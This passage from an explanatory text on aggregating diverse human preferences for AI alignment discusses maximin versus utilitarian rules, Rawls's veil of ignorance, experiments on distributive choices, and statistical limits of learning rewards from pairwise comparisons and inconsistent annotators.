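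Applying maximin to final outcomes instead conflicts with the third premise. Imagine two coin tosses, where the first saves one patient or the other and the second saves both or neither. Each patient has an even chance of survival either way, and so has no reason to prefer one toss. Maximin applied to final outcomes ranks the second toss higher, because the worst-off patient is certain to die under the first but may survive under the second. Overriding the patients' own indifference is harder to defend, so the first reply seems stronger, although it requires its defender to accept a theory of social choice that departs from expected utility.

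Another objection, associated with Amartya Sen and John Weymark, is that even though the theorem is mathematically valid, its utilities describe how people choose among lotteries and need not measure how well off people are. Suppose the figures in the four-policy table measure well-being, and every user judges risks by the logarithm of well-being. Adding their utilities then means adding logarithms, which ranks the policies the same way as multiplying the original figures. The theorem's weighted sum would therefore select B, the Nash choice, rather than A.

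### Rawls's original position and the charge of extreme caution

The philosopher John Rawls argued for giving priority to the worst-off with a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society from an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance. As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* describes it, they do not know their own status, race, gender, abilities, education or psychological dispositions. They therefore cannot tailor the principles to their own advantage.

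Rawls thought that people in this position would compare principles by their worst results because they have no basis for estimating the odds of ending up in each social position. Their choice also binds them for life, and some outcomes would be intolerable. And if one principle guarantees a decent minimum, they care much less about what they might gain above it. They would therefore accept inequalities only when these most benefit the least advantaged, a rule he called the difference principle.

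Rawls's principle is narrower than the maximin used in machine-learning papers. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes him as applying it to income, wealth and the design of organisations with differences in authority. It comes after a principle of equal basic liberties. Rawls did not propose it for scoring individual decisions by the satisfaction they give.

Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment to reach the opposite conclusion. He argued that if you don't know who you will be, you should assume an equal chance of being anyone. In the four-policy example, that means a 50% chance of being in X, 30% of being in Y and 20% of being in Z. Your expected utility under a policy is then its average utility, so you choose A. In a 1975 reply to Rawls, he imagined someone in New York who must choose between a dull, badly paid local job and a much better one in Chicago, which would require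 taking a flight that might crash. A person who compared only the worst outcomes would have to stay in New York, however unlikely a crash was.

Rawls replied that he did not recommend maximin for everyday risks, where people know something about the odds. This answers the flight example but leaves open why ignorance should lead to such extreme caution in the original position. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* attributes Rawls's conclusion to pessimism and an aversion to risk and ambiguity.

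Each power mean implies a level of caution. If a chooser treats a policy as a lottery over positions and has what economists call constant relative risk aversion, at level 1 − p, then W_p is the guaranteed amount they would value the same as the lottery. A chooser with risk aversion below about 0.8 would pick A, one between 0.8 and 3 would pick B, and one above 3 would pick C. Maximin corresponds to infinite risk aversion. A cautious person behind the veil might therefore have good reason to reject the utilitarian choice without coming close to maximin.

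Rawls's conditions fit some of an AI system's decisions better than others. Developers often know roughly how many people belong to each group, and a user who gets a slightly dull answer can ask again or switch to another product. But if bad advice could kill someone or take away their only income, the outcome is intolerable and the person cannot undo it. Rawls's argument therefore supports a guaranteed minimum in cases like these more strongly than it supports maximin in every response.

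### Large losses for a trifling gain

Under maximin, any gain to the worst-off, however small, outweighs any loss to others that leaves them above the worst-off. Suppose policy F gives every member of X and Y 100 and every member of Z 3.99. Maximin ranks F below policy C, which gives each member of X 6, each member of Y 5 and each member of Z 4. Moving from F to C takes a total of 755 points from the eight people in X and Y and gives the two people in Z 0.01 each.

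Leximin doesn't help, because it compares the next worst-off only when the worst-off are exactly tied, and 4 and 3.99 are not. Priority weights do help, because with a fixed weight on Z, C beats F only if a point for Z counts 37,750 times as much as a point for anyone else. Among the power means, C beats F only when p is below about −16.

A floor solves the problem only if it is set at the right level. With a floor of 3.5, F wins easily, but with a floor of 4, F is ineligible and C wins, so a trivial difference again decides the outcome. Instead of excluding options below the floor, designers could penalize them more the further they fall below it, but this turns the floor into a form of priority weighting.

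Defenders of maximin have a counterexample to priority weights. Suppose the worst-off person's points count ten times as much as everyone else's. Reducing that person from 4 to 1 is a loss of 30 weighted points. If 3,001 comfortable people each gain 0.01, the total gain is 30.01, so the exchange counts as an improvement. A higher weight only raises the number of people needed. Anyone who thinks that no number of trivial benefits can justify a severe harm needs a floor or something similar, and must accept sharp differences in how people near it are treated. This matters in practice for an assistant with millions of users, because tiny conveniences can easily add up to more than a serious harm to a few.

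### What people choose when they help others

Philosophical arguments have not settled the choice, so researchers have asked what people would do. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked Americans recruited online to imagine managing a hotel and choosing one drink to serve to two guests. A table showed how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. In one example, each drink fit a different rule: the most equal drink gave the guests 3 and 4, the best for the worse-off guest gave 5 and 8, the one with the highest total gave 4 and 11, and the one that made a single guest as happy as possible gave 2 and 12. Each participant made 20 such choices, and the researchers worked out which of the four rules best described them.

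Maximin best described the choices of 83% of the 36 participants in the basic version. When a robot was to serve the drinks, it best described those of 63% of 35 participants, though the overall pattern of choices did not differ significantly. The share fell to 48% when participants imagined being one of the guests without knowing which. Their choices shifted towards the highest total, and some participants described choosing as a gamble, saying for example that one guest might as well be very happy.

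In another experiment, participants served two or three drinks in succession to the same guests. Maximin fitted each choice taken alone less well than in the basic version, but it best described the combined choices of 87% of people over two drinks and 71% over three. Participants seem to have let a guest do badly in one round and made up for it in the next. For an AI system that answers the same people many times, this favours applying a concern for the worst-off to what people receive over time instead of to each response separately.

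The percentages overstate the support for strict maximin. The study offered no category for moderate priority to the worst-off, and someone who used W_p with p = −1 would also choose the second drink in the example. There were only two guests, so participants never had to weigh one person's gain against losses for many. All the utilities were positive and the stakes were low.

Earlier studies also disagreed with each other. Gates and colleagues describe an experiment by Herreiner and Puppe in which participants gave three people exactly 45 each when they could have given them 48, 60 and 52. The equal split left all three people worse off, though the participants had to add up several items and may have missed the better option. Engelmann and Strobel found considerable support for the highest total, but Fehr and colleagues found much less when they repeated the study with people who did not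 study economics.

### Choosing a principle for an AI system behind the veil

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested Rawls's idea in five studies with 2,508 online participants. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, whose fields held different numbers of trees. Participants chose between two principles for the group's AI assistant: help those with the poorest fields, or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. Some chose before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards. Participants believed that their own harvest determined their bonus, though in the first study everyone received the maximum. In most of the studies they also believed that the other group members were people, though all were computer programs.

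Not knowing their position made participants more likely to choose help for the worst-off in four of the five studies, with odds ratios of 9.3, 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5. The 2.6 and 2.2 are more reliable because they come from the two large studies. An odds ratio of 2.6 would turn an even split into roughly 72 to 28. The fifth study replaced the descriptions with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no significant effect. With 235 participants, it could have missed a modest effect, but the result suggests that some of the effect depends on words such as "most disadvantaged".

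The researchers then gave each participant a new position and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off would now gain by switching. Of these, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of the others. The veil did not make the choice of the highest total more stable, as 29% of those who had made it behind the veil kept it, compared with 33% of the others. This is some evidence for Rawls's claim that people stand by what they choose behind the veil.

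Weidinger and colleagues also argue that fairness explains the choices better than caution does. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because participants explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just decided to help the most disadvantaged will naturally call that fair. Participants also had only two principles to choose from, so those who would have preferred a floor couldn't choose it.

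The veil seems to have opposite effects in the two experiments, moving people towards the worst-off in the tree game and towards the highest total in the drinks task. The comparison groups probably explain the difference. In the tree game, people without a veil knew which principle would earn them more, and the veil removed the temptation to choose it. In the drinks task, people without a veil were already impartial, and the veil turned the decision into a gamble by giving them an imaginary stake. If developers want impartial judgement, asking people with no stake may work at least as well as asking people to imagine that they could be anyone.

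People who accept a principle may also reject its results. Andersson, Lambrecht and Miettinen (2023), in *Personal and societal conflict of distributive principles and preferences*, asked 2,295 Britons whether they accepted a principle for dividing income, then had them choose between income distributions for ten strangers in eight decisions. The researchers pointed out contradictions to a random half of the participants and let them revise either the principle or the choice. Most people dropped the principle, whether it was maximin, the utilitarian rule, minimizing overall inequality, or a "leaky-bucket" principle, which approves transfers from richer to poorer people even when some of the money is lost on the way.

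Only one principle retained most of its supporters: money should be transferred from a richer person to a poorer one whenever none is lost. Every power mean with p below 1 increases with such transfers, so this finding supports giving some priority to the worst-off but doesn't settle how much. People disagree about how much loss is acceptable, which p measures. A small transfer from someone with 8 to someone with 4 is worthwhile if less than half of it is lost when p = 0, or less than seven-eighths when p = −2.

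### Learning a redistribution scheme from votes

Developers can let people experience different schemes and vote on them instead of choosing a principle. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) did this with a four-player investment game in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, from 2 to 10. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a scheme divided it among them.

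Sharing the fund equally discourages investment, because each coin a player invests returns only 0.4 coins to that player. *Deep mechanism design* explains that returning 1.6 coins to each player for every coin they invest solves this problem but preserves the initial inequality, so the less wealthy majority dislike it. Another scheme, called liberal egalitarian, pays players according to the fraction of their own coins that they invested.

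The researchers trained neural networks to play and vote as humans did, then used reinforcement learning to find the scheme that would win the most votes from these networks. They tested it on 2,508 new people, who played under the learned scheme and one rival, then voted between the two. The learned scheme won 66.2% of votes against equal sharing, 60.8% against returns in proportion to investment, and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian scheme. When the starting amounts were most unequal, it had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian scheme (47.4%).

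Like its closest rival, the learned scheme rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they invested, but it paid almost nothing to those who invested less than about half. A version trained on perfectly self-interested simulated players favoured the three poorer players much more strongly. The richest player soon stopped investing, and everyone lost. Of the people who tried both schemes, 57.2% preferred the original. The four-policy table leaves out such reactions because its utilities are fixed. Where people can change what they contribute, designers need to apply their welfare rule to the outcomes after people have responded to it.

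Votes in this experiment favoured the disadvantaged partly because three of the four voters were poor. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that majority voting can sacrifice a minority, and suggest adding protections to the training objective. In the four-policy example, Z has only two of the ten votes, and the same procedure would choose A. The experiment shows that people will support redistribution that rewards effort, but majority voting cannot replace a rule that protects the worst-off.

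### Inferring the rule from past decisions

Officials, charities and courts already trade some people's welfare against others', usually without stating a formula. Pardeshi and colleagues show how to infer one. Their method takes the utility each option would have given each person affected, and either a score for each option or the decision-maker's choices between pairs of options. It then searches for the value of p, and if necessary the weights w_i, that best reproduce the decisions.

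Choices can narrow down p quickly, as the four-policy example shows. If a decision-maker with known weights prefers B to A, p must be below about 0.2, and if they also prefer B to C, p must be above about −2. The number of choices the method may need grows only with the logarithm of the number of people affected.

The number of choices needed grows much faster, slightly more than in proportion to the number of people, when the weights are unknown too, because strong concern for the worst-off can look like favouritism. Someone who prefers C to A might have a p well below zero, or might have p = 1 and count members of Z more than 4.3 times as heavily as everyone else. Choices in which Z is not the worst-off group can distinguish these explanations. If a fraction ρ of the recorded choices are wrong at random, the number needed also grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is about 1.6 for 10%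 errors and 25 for 40%.

Pardeshi and colleagues tested an algorithm on simulated data and on decisions about where a US charity should send donated food. The algorithm could help a developer who trusts certain decision-makers but cannot get them to state a rule. It could also reveal that an institution gives the worst-off less priority than it claims.

However, the method can only find rules within the family. A decision-maker who insists on a floor of 3 would reject a policy that gives X and Y 100 and Z 2.99, and choose B instead. If Z's share rose to 3, the same person would prefer that policy to C. The first choice requires a very low p, which the second rules out, so no single value of p reproduces both. Even a good fit shows only what the decision-makers did. If a food charity has neglected remote villages for years, the learned formula will reproduce the neglect, perhaps as a low weight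 on their residents.

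## Making gains comparable and collecting enough answers

In the last section, we took the numbers in the four-policy table as given. Developers have to get such numbers from people's answers, and rules that favour the worst-off need information that ordinary comparisons leave out. When we call Z the worst-off group under policy A, we compare different people by saying that Z's 1 is less than X's 10. Nothing that X's members reveal about their own preferences can establish this. If we divide all of X's numbers by 10, they still describe people who rank the policies in the order A, B, C, D and value the step from C to B as much as the step from B to A.

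### Which comparisons each rule needs

A change of scale for one group can decide which policy wins.

| Change to the table | Utilitarian rule | Maximin | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | C | B |
| Divide X's numbers by 10 | A and B tie | A | B |
| Add 5 to Z's numbers | A | A and B tie | A |

After the division, X has 1 under A, 0.8 under B, 0.6 under C and 0.35 under D. No other group has less than X under any policy, so maximin picks X's favourite, A. Adding 5 to Z's numbers makes the lowest figure 6 under both A and B, and 5 under C.

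The utilitarian rule needs comparable gains, maximin needs comparable levels, and Nash welfare needs a meaningful zero. The utilitarian rule doesn't need a common zero, because adding a constant to one group's numbers raises every policy's average equally. Nash welfare doesn't need a common unit, because dividing X's numbers by 10 divides every product by the same factor. Maximin depends only on how levels rank, not on the sizes of the differences, so squaring every number in the table would not change its choice.

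These requirements also explain why voting theory has so many impossibility results. Arrow's theorem shows that no voting procedure can satisfy a short list of efficiency and fairness conditions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) cites d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), who traced the theorem to its assumption that utilities are only rankings and cannot be compared between people. Once some comparison is possible, rules such as the utilitarian one become available.

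### Rewards learned from comparisons have no common zero

Suppose the developers know which group each answer came from and fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each group. Such a model fixes only the differences between a group's rewards, so Z's answers fit the rewards 1, 3, 4 and 3.5 as well as they fit 6, 8, 9 and 8.5. More data won't help, because both sets of rewards predict the same probabilities for every possible comparison. A program that looks for the lowest learned reward across groups is therefore comparing numbers with arbitrary zero points.

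*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) works out which rules avoid this problem. A usable rule must rank two responses the same way even if a different constant is added to each group's rewards. The ranking can therefore depend only on how much each group gains or loses between the responses. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of rewards has this property, which rules out both maximin and Nash welfare.

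It still allows some concern for the worst-off. Shirali and colleagues favour equal weights for everyone, but they grant that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more. In the four-policy example, counting Z's points five times selects B whatever the constants are. Evidence that Z deserves the extra weight has to come from outside the comparisons, for example from data on income or health.

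Even a weighted sum needs a common unit, and Bradley-Terry provides one only if everyone answers with equal care. Suppose members of Z have a gap of 2 between two policies. If they answer in a hurry, they may choose the better policy 73% of the time instead of 88%, and the fitted gap will be 1. Careful answers from people who cared half as much would give the same fitted gap.

### Three ways to set the scale

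Developers who want to use maximin anyway can put the groups on a common scale, measure gains from a shared baseline, or measure regret, which is how much a group loses compared with its best outcome. The table shows the lowest value any group gets under each policy. Regret appears as a negative number, so higher is better in every row.

| Scale | A | B | C | D | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
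| Original figures | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | C |
| Each group's worst policy is 0 and its best is 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0 | B |
| Gain over policy A | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6.5 | A |
| Gain over policy D | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | C |
| Regret | −3 | −2 | −4 | −6.5 | B |

The 0-to-1 scale assumes that the distance between the best and worst policies matters equally to everyone. Z's numbers span 3 points and X's span 6.5, so the rescaling makes a point for Z count more than twice as much as a point for X. It would do the same for a group with almost nothing at stake. The scale also depends on which options are available. Suppose someone adds a policy that is the same as D for X and Y but gives Z −20. Nobody would choose it, but it stretches Z's scale so much that A rises from 0 to 0.88 for Z, and maximin now picks A. Fixed reference points, such as an answer that puts the user in hospital, would avoid this.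 Somebody would still have to judge that those outcomes are equally good or bad for everyone. (People can also exploit such a scale by exaggerating, which a later section discusses.)

The model's behaviour before training could serve as a shared baseline. Counting only gains from there assumes that the baseline leaves everyone equally well off, or that existing differences don't matter. It also favours the status quo, because the baseline scores zero and another policy can beat it only by benefiting every group. If the baseline is policy A, B or C, the baseline wins. If it is D, C wins because everyone prefers C to D. A mixed baseline leaves more room for change. If the original model followed each policy a quarter of the time, B would win because only B improves on that mixture for all three groups.

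Regret cancels the unknown constant, since the constant raises a group's best outcome and its actual outcome equally. But it still needs a common unit, and it treats each group's favourite outcome as what that group is due. Minimising the largest regret, as some training methods do, can therefore rule out a policy that helps the worst-off group because the best-off group would lose too much. In the table, it rules out C because X would get 4 less than under A, although X would still have 6 and Z only 4. Regret also depends on which policies are available. Adding a policy that gives X 12 and everyone else nothing increases X's regret under every existing policy by 2. The largest regret is then 3 under A and 4 under B, so minimising it selects A.

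All these scales fit the same answers, so a developer who claims to have protected the worst-off should state which scale they used and give a reason beyond convenience. A shared baseline makes sense if the aim is to ensure nobody loses from an update, but not if the aim is to correct a disadvantage that the current model already causes.

### What one answer per person leaves out

The developers often don't know which group an answer came from, and each person has answered very few questions. Halpern and colleagues give an example of what the developers miss as a result. One response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but maximin and Nash welfare favour the response that is worth 2 to everyone. If each person compares the two once, half choose each response, which is also the result if everyone finds them equally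 good and chooses at random.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether disagreement in such data reflects lasting differences between people, ties hidden by a forced choice, or both. The distinction matters for the worst-off because a tie harms nobody, but if people really are divided, either response will disappoint half the population.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that collecting one anonymous answer per person can also fail to reveal the average reward. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to other models of how people choose. They start from any population, multiply everyone's rewards by a large number such as 100, and add indifferent people until the original members are 1% of the total. The average reward for each response is unchanged, but 99% of answers are now coin tosses. As the multiplier grows, the comparisons approach 50–50 whatever the original members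 wanted, so no method can recover the ranking by average reward.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless proves that one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. The results are compatible because Ge and colleagues make stronger assumptions. They describe each response by a list of features, such as detail and formality, and assume that a person's utility for it is a weighted sum of those features, with weights that can differ from person to person. They also assume that the developers can find pairs of responses that differ in any chosen combination of features, and that the squares of each person's weights add up to 1.

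That last condition matters most because it rules out both the indifferent crowd and the few people with enormous stakes, so each answer comes from someone who cares as much overall as anyone else. Developers can then ask random questions and average the results. Each answer shows which side of a dividing line a person's weights lie on, and over all possible questions these answers add up to the average weights. The assumption simplifies the mathematics but is doubtful in cases like the Pell Grant, where a minority has far more at stake.

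Even with these assumptions, a developer who asks each person for only one comparison cannot learn anything certain about inequality. Suppose half of one population likes detail and the other half dislikes it just as strongly, while hardly anyone cares about formality. In a second population, people are divided in the same way over formality and hardly care about detail. Every possible question splits both populations 50–50, so the developer could not tell from the answers whether a very detailed response would divide people sharply or hardly matter to them.

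### Asking each person for more

Asking each person a second question can distinguish these two populations. Suppose everyone compares two pairs of responses, where the more detailed response is slightly more formal in the first pair and slightly less formal in the second. Each person will choose the more detailed response both times or neither time if the population is divided over detail, but only once if it is divided over formality. Each question still splits the population 50–50, but comparing each person's two answers shows what people disagree about.

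Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the entire distribution of people's weights, not just how widely they vary, though estimating it well may take many more people. One question per person is also enough if it asks whether they strongly prefer one response to another, with a fixed threshold for "strongly". Many datasets already record how strong a preference is. The proof for these graded answers requires finer control over how much the two responses differ, and it requires people to understand the threshold in the same way.

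Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) studied a similar model in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, but with people who choose according to Bradley-Terry instead of always picking the better response. Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram and colleagues also found one comparison per person insufficient for objectives that account for inequality. Chidambaram and colleagues considered answers richer than a choice between two, which *What Does Disagreement Mean?* describes as ternary or ranking-based feedback.

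Knowing the distribution lets developers penalise inequality directly. One formula that Ge and colleagues discuss takes the average of people's utilities and subtracts α times their standard deviation. In the four-policy table, A scores highest when α is below 0.6, then B up to about 0.98, then C up to 2.3. Above that, D scores highest, even though C is better for every group. A penalty on spread can therefore favour a more equal policy that leaves even the worst-off group with less.

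Another approach is to show people three responses and ask which is best. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, assume that people's utilities follow a joint normal distribution, with correlations that show whether people who like one response tend to like another. Best-of-three answers can identify these correlations, but pairwise comparisons cannot. If the average utilities are all equal, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are. Now suppose, with the same equal averages, that responses a and b appeal to the same people and the appeal of c is independent of both. Then c is best for about half the population, and a and b for a quarter each. If all three were independent, each would be best for a third.

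Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that such answers identify all the averages and correlations, up to a common scale. But a normal distribution is a bell curve, with most people near the middle. It describes gradual differences in taste better than it describes a small, distinct group such as Z, whose interests may be overlooked because they lie in the tail.

Echenique and colleagues use response times so that each person needs to answer only one question. They assume the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold in favour of one response. Evidence builds up faster when the difference in utility is larger, so people with strong preferences answer quickly. Without the response times, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

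Their method gives each choice a weight that is large for quick answers and close to zero for slow ones, then averages the weighted choices. The result converges to the average utility difference, even if nobody answers twice and the threshold is unknown. The method estimates the threshold from the same data, and the fastest responses are the most informative. In synthetic tests and on a dataset of people choosing between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, it did as well as a method that was given the threshold. A method that used only the choices had a bias that more data did not remove.

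These theorems concern the average, but we can also use the same model to tell an indifferent group from a divided one. With a threshold of 1, indifferent people take 1 unit of time to answer on average, and people with a utility gap of 1 in either direction take 0.76. A 50–50 split with quick answers therefore suggests two opposed camps.

The main condition is that everyone shares the same threshold. Someone reading in a second language may take longer for reasons unrelated to how much they care, and the method would then give their answer too little weight. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for reading time and for unequal thresholds. These adjustments would matter a great deal for long chatbot responses, because reading may take up most of the recorded time. Standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response times.

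Even with these extra answers, we still have to choose a zero point for each person's utilities. In the earlier example, one response was worth 2 to everyone, and the divisive one was worth 3 to half and 1 to the other half. If we lower all utilities by 1 for the people who prefer the divisive response and raise them by 1 for everyone else, the divisive response is worth 2 to everyone, and the other is worth 1 to half and 3 to half. Nobody's gains or losses have changed, so everyone would answer every comparison as before, but maximin and Nash welfare now favour the divisive response.

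Ge and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that a response whose features are all zero has zero utility for everyone. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons don't determine the constant in each person's utility, and set each person's average utility across the responses to zero. Richer questions can therefore show how sharply people disagree, but developers still need a reason to believe that one person is worse off than another.

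### Linking answers from the same person

Shirali and colleagues also examine whether developers can estimate disagreement without knowing who answered. They measure it as the variance across people in the reward gap between two responses. Most practical methods work by minimising an average loss over the data, and they prove that no such method can reliably estimate this variance from anonymous answers, however many answers developers collect.

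Names are unnecessary, though. It is enough to record that the same person gave two particular answers. A model trained on such linked answers can predict q, the chance that a random person would choose a response both times if asked the same question twice independently. Let m be the share who choose it once, and s the slope of the logistic function at the average reward gap. The variance is then approximately

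(q − m²) / s²

If everyone is indifferent, q is 0.25, m is 0.5 and the formula gives zero. If half the people have a gap of 1 and half have a gap of −1, m is still 0.5 but q rises to 0.30. With s = 0.25, the estimated variance is about 0.85, close to the true value of 1.

Shirali and colleagues use this estimate to correct direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Uncorrected DPO follows the Borda rule, as RLHF does. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. In a small simulation, the correction moved the policy closer to the one with the highest average reward.

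The developers can recover that policy exactly if one member of each user type answers every question. If the types' reward gaps for a pair of responses are 4, −1.5 and −1.5, only 45% of pooled answers favour the first response, although it has the higher average reward. But under Bradley-Terry, the odds of a unanimous vote for the first response against a unanimous vote for the second are exp(4 − 1.5 − 1.5), or 2.7 to 1. The developers can therefore use unanimous votes to calculate the sum of the gaps, which takes the intensity of each type's preference into account.

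However, all three agree only 4.5% of the time in this example. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss function that trains the policy directly and converges to the right answer must discard every case of disagreement. When they fine-tuned a language model with eight billion parameters for three simulated types of user, agreement with the average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the simulated users answered each question repeatedly until they agreed, which real people would not do. A more practical option is to fit a reward model for each type and average them, which uses all the answers but requires more training and storage.

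### Fairness across many cases

Linked answers may still miss the kind of fairness people want if each question concerns a single case. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) studies people who care about how a whole decision rule behaves. For example, someone may want a rule to avoid harming one group disproportionately. What that person wants in one case then depends on what the rule does in the others.

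Suppose an assistant gets two similar requests. For each, it can give an answer worth 3 to X and 1 to Z, or one worth 1 to X and 3 to Z. A person who wants to help whoever has received less would favour one answer of each kind, so that X and Z each get 4 in total. But that person would have no preference if asked about either request alone. The developers would record indifference and might train an assistant that favours X both times, leaving X with 6 and Z with 2.

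Flanigan and Si show that some concerns of this kind cannot be detected from comparisons of single cases, even by developers who suspect they exist. Other concerns do affect the answers, but a learner that treats each case separately can misread them and infer a rule the person would strongly dislike. Ge and colleagues found different limits, which involve inequality within a single response. Flanigan and Si's results also fit the hotel experiment in the last section, where participants' concern for the worse-off guest was clearer over several drinks than in each choice alone.

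Forced choices also cause problems when a person's priorities conflict. Someone may care both about saving as many people as possible and about saving family members, and have no settled answer when they can't do both. Flanigan and Si simulated people who resolved such conflicts in various ways, including at random, and found that forcing them to choose made learning less accurate, considerably so on some measures. Letting them say they were undecided greatly reduced the number of questions needed. Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly about their priorities and using the replies to interpret their choices. For fairness across cases, this seems more promising than collecting more single-case comparisons, though Andersson and colleagues found that people may endorse a principle and then reject its results.

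### Deciding whom to ask more

Asking people all these questions costs money, so many projects collect only some of the answers from people and use a language model to guess the rest. The guesses are often more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to allocate a limited number of human answers. It scores how well the data represent each person as 1 minus the average squared error of that person's labels, treating answers the person gave as error-free.

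They combine these scores using the same family of formulas as the power means in the last section. The method repeatedly selects the question with the largest estimated improvement in the combined score. The value of a question is roughly its expected reduction in error, multiplied by any extra weight for the person's group and by

(U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

where U is the person's current score and ρ plays the role of p. In the main experiments ρ was either 1, which ignores inequality, or −5. At −5, a small improvement for someone with a score of 0.6 counts about four times as much as the same improvement for someone with 0.9.

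The developers can't know how wrong a guess is before asking the person, so Ding and colleagues estimate the error with three other language models. If the main model gives a 90% chance that a person prefers a response and the others give 40% on average, the expected squared error is 0.49, and the question becomes a high priority.

In tests with synthetic user profiles, the method used true labels for 20% of the comparisons, prioritizing a designated group and poorly represented people. Policies trained on the resulting data closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive quality between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. The method also improved the labels for the worst-represented tenth of profiles. The "human" labels came from existing datasets, not from people answering questions during the experiments.

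The method makes sure that the data represent people accurately, but not that those people are well off. A utilitarian developer who knew Z's preferences perfectly would still choose A. The method's error estimates could also fail for the people it is meant to find. If all the language models are wrong about a group in the same way, they will agree, the estimated error will be low, and the method will ask that group few questions, if any. Reserving some of the budget for randomly chosen questions would help reveal such mistakes.

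## When stated preferences differ from underlying ones

The methods in the last section help developers collect more answers, but they treat each answer as evidence of what the person wants. A stated preference is what a person says or clicks when asked. An underlying preference is what the person would endorse if they had relevant information, time to think and no reason to misreport. Researchers dispute whether people always have an underlying preference.

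Even honest answers can differ from underlying preferences. (A later section covers deliberate misreporting.) People may have no settled opinion, act on impulse or by mistake, lack information, or have become used to having little. A test that detects one of these problems can miss the others. Being used to having little does the most damage to rules that favour the worst-off.

### People with no settled opinion

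In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several political issues, Americans' answers hardly predicted what the same people said when asked again later. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and had answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences because labellers can behave like Converse's respondents. They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, people choose differently when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. Non-attitudes carry no information, but constructed preferences carry some, since someone who picks one response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it.

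Developers can look for both by repeating a question later, rewording it or swapping the order of the responses. If someone picks the first response with probability p each time, independently, two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This probability is 50% for someone who tosses a coin and 62.5% for someone with the weak preference just described.

These tests miss people who consistently answer a different question from the one the developers intended. One labeller may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each will repeat their own answers next month, so their disagreement will look like a difference in values.

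### Inconsistent answers in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets: PRISM, in which people score chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where the same person had scored two near-identical items. In 20% of these cases, the scores were at least 15 points apart.

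They then examined 44 cases in which someone gave such different scores to exactly the same response. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion or carelessness, and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive.

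The 44 cases show that such answers exist but not how common they are, because the researchers chose them for being inconsistent and classified them by their own judgement. PRISM participants also scored competing responses side by side, so a greeting's score may have depended on the responses beside it.

In PluriHarms, 36% of 673 pairs of ratings were at least 15 points apart, but most of the 673 pairs are for prompts that the paper says deserve different ratings. Three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words provide a fairer test. For these, 71% of paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways around a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

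Annotators who were more consistent than the median also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the rest did, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This is the paper's most important result, because it suggests that annotators' errors shift the average instead of cancelling out. The scale may explain part of the difference, though, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent and so will look both strict and reliable.

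Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to run such checks before choosing a rule for combining answers. Developers would discard or discount non-attitudes, reword questions that produce constructed preferences, and fix confusing tasks. They would then apply methods for representing disagreement only to genuine preferences. No one has tested whether this produces better reward models. Demographic and ideological traits explained little about who answered inconsistently, so discounting inconsistent annotators would not obviously silence one group.

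Developers might reply that a reward model already allows for noise. If people who answer at random are spread evenly across the population, they shrink the fitted reward gaps but don't change which response scores higher. But if most of them belong to one group, they make the preferences of that group's other members look weaker than they are, as the hurried answers in the last section did.

### Impulse and the inversion problem

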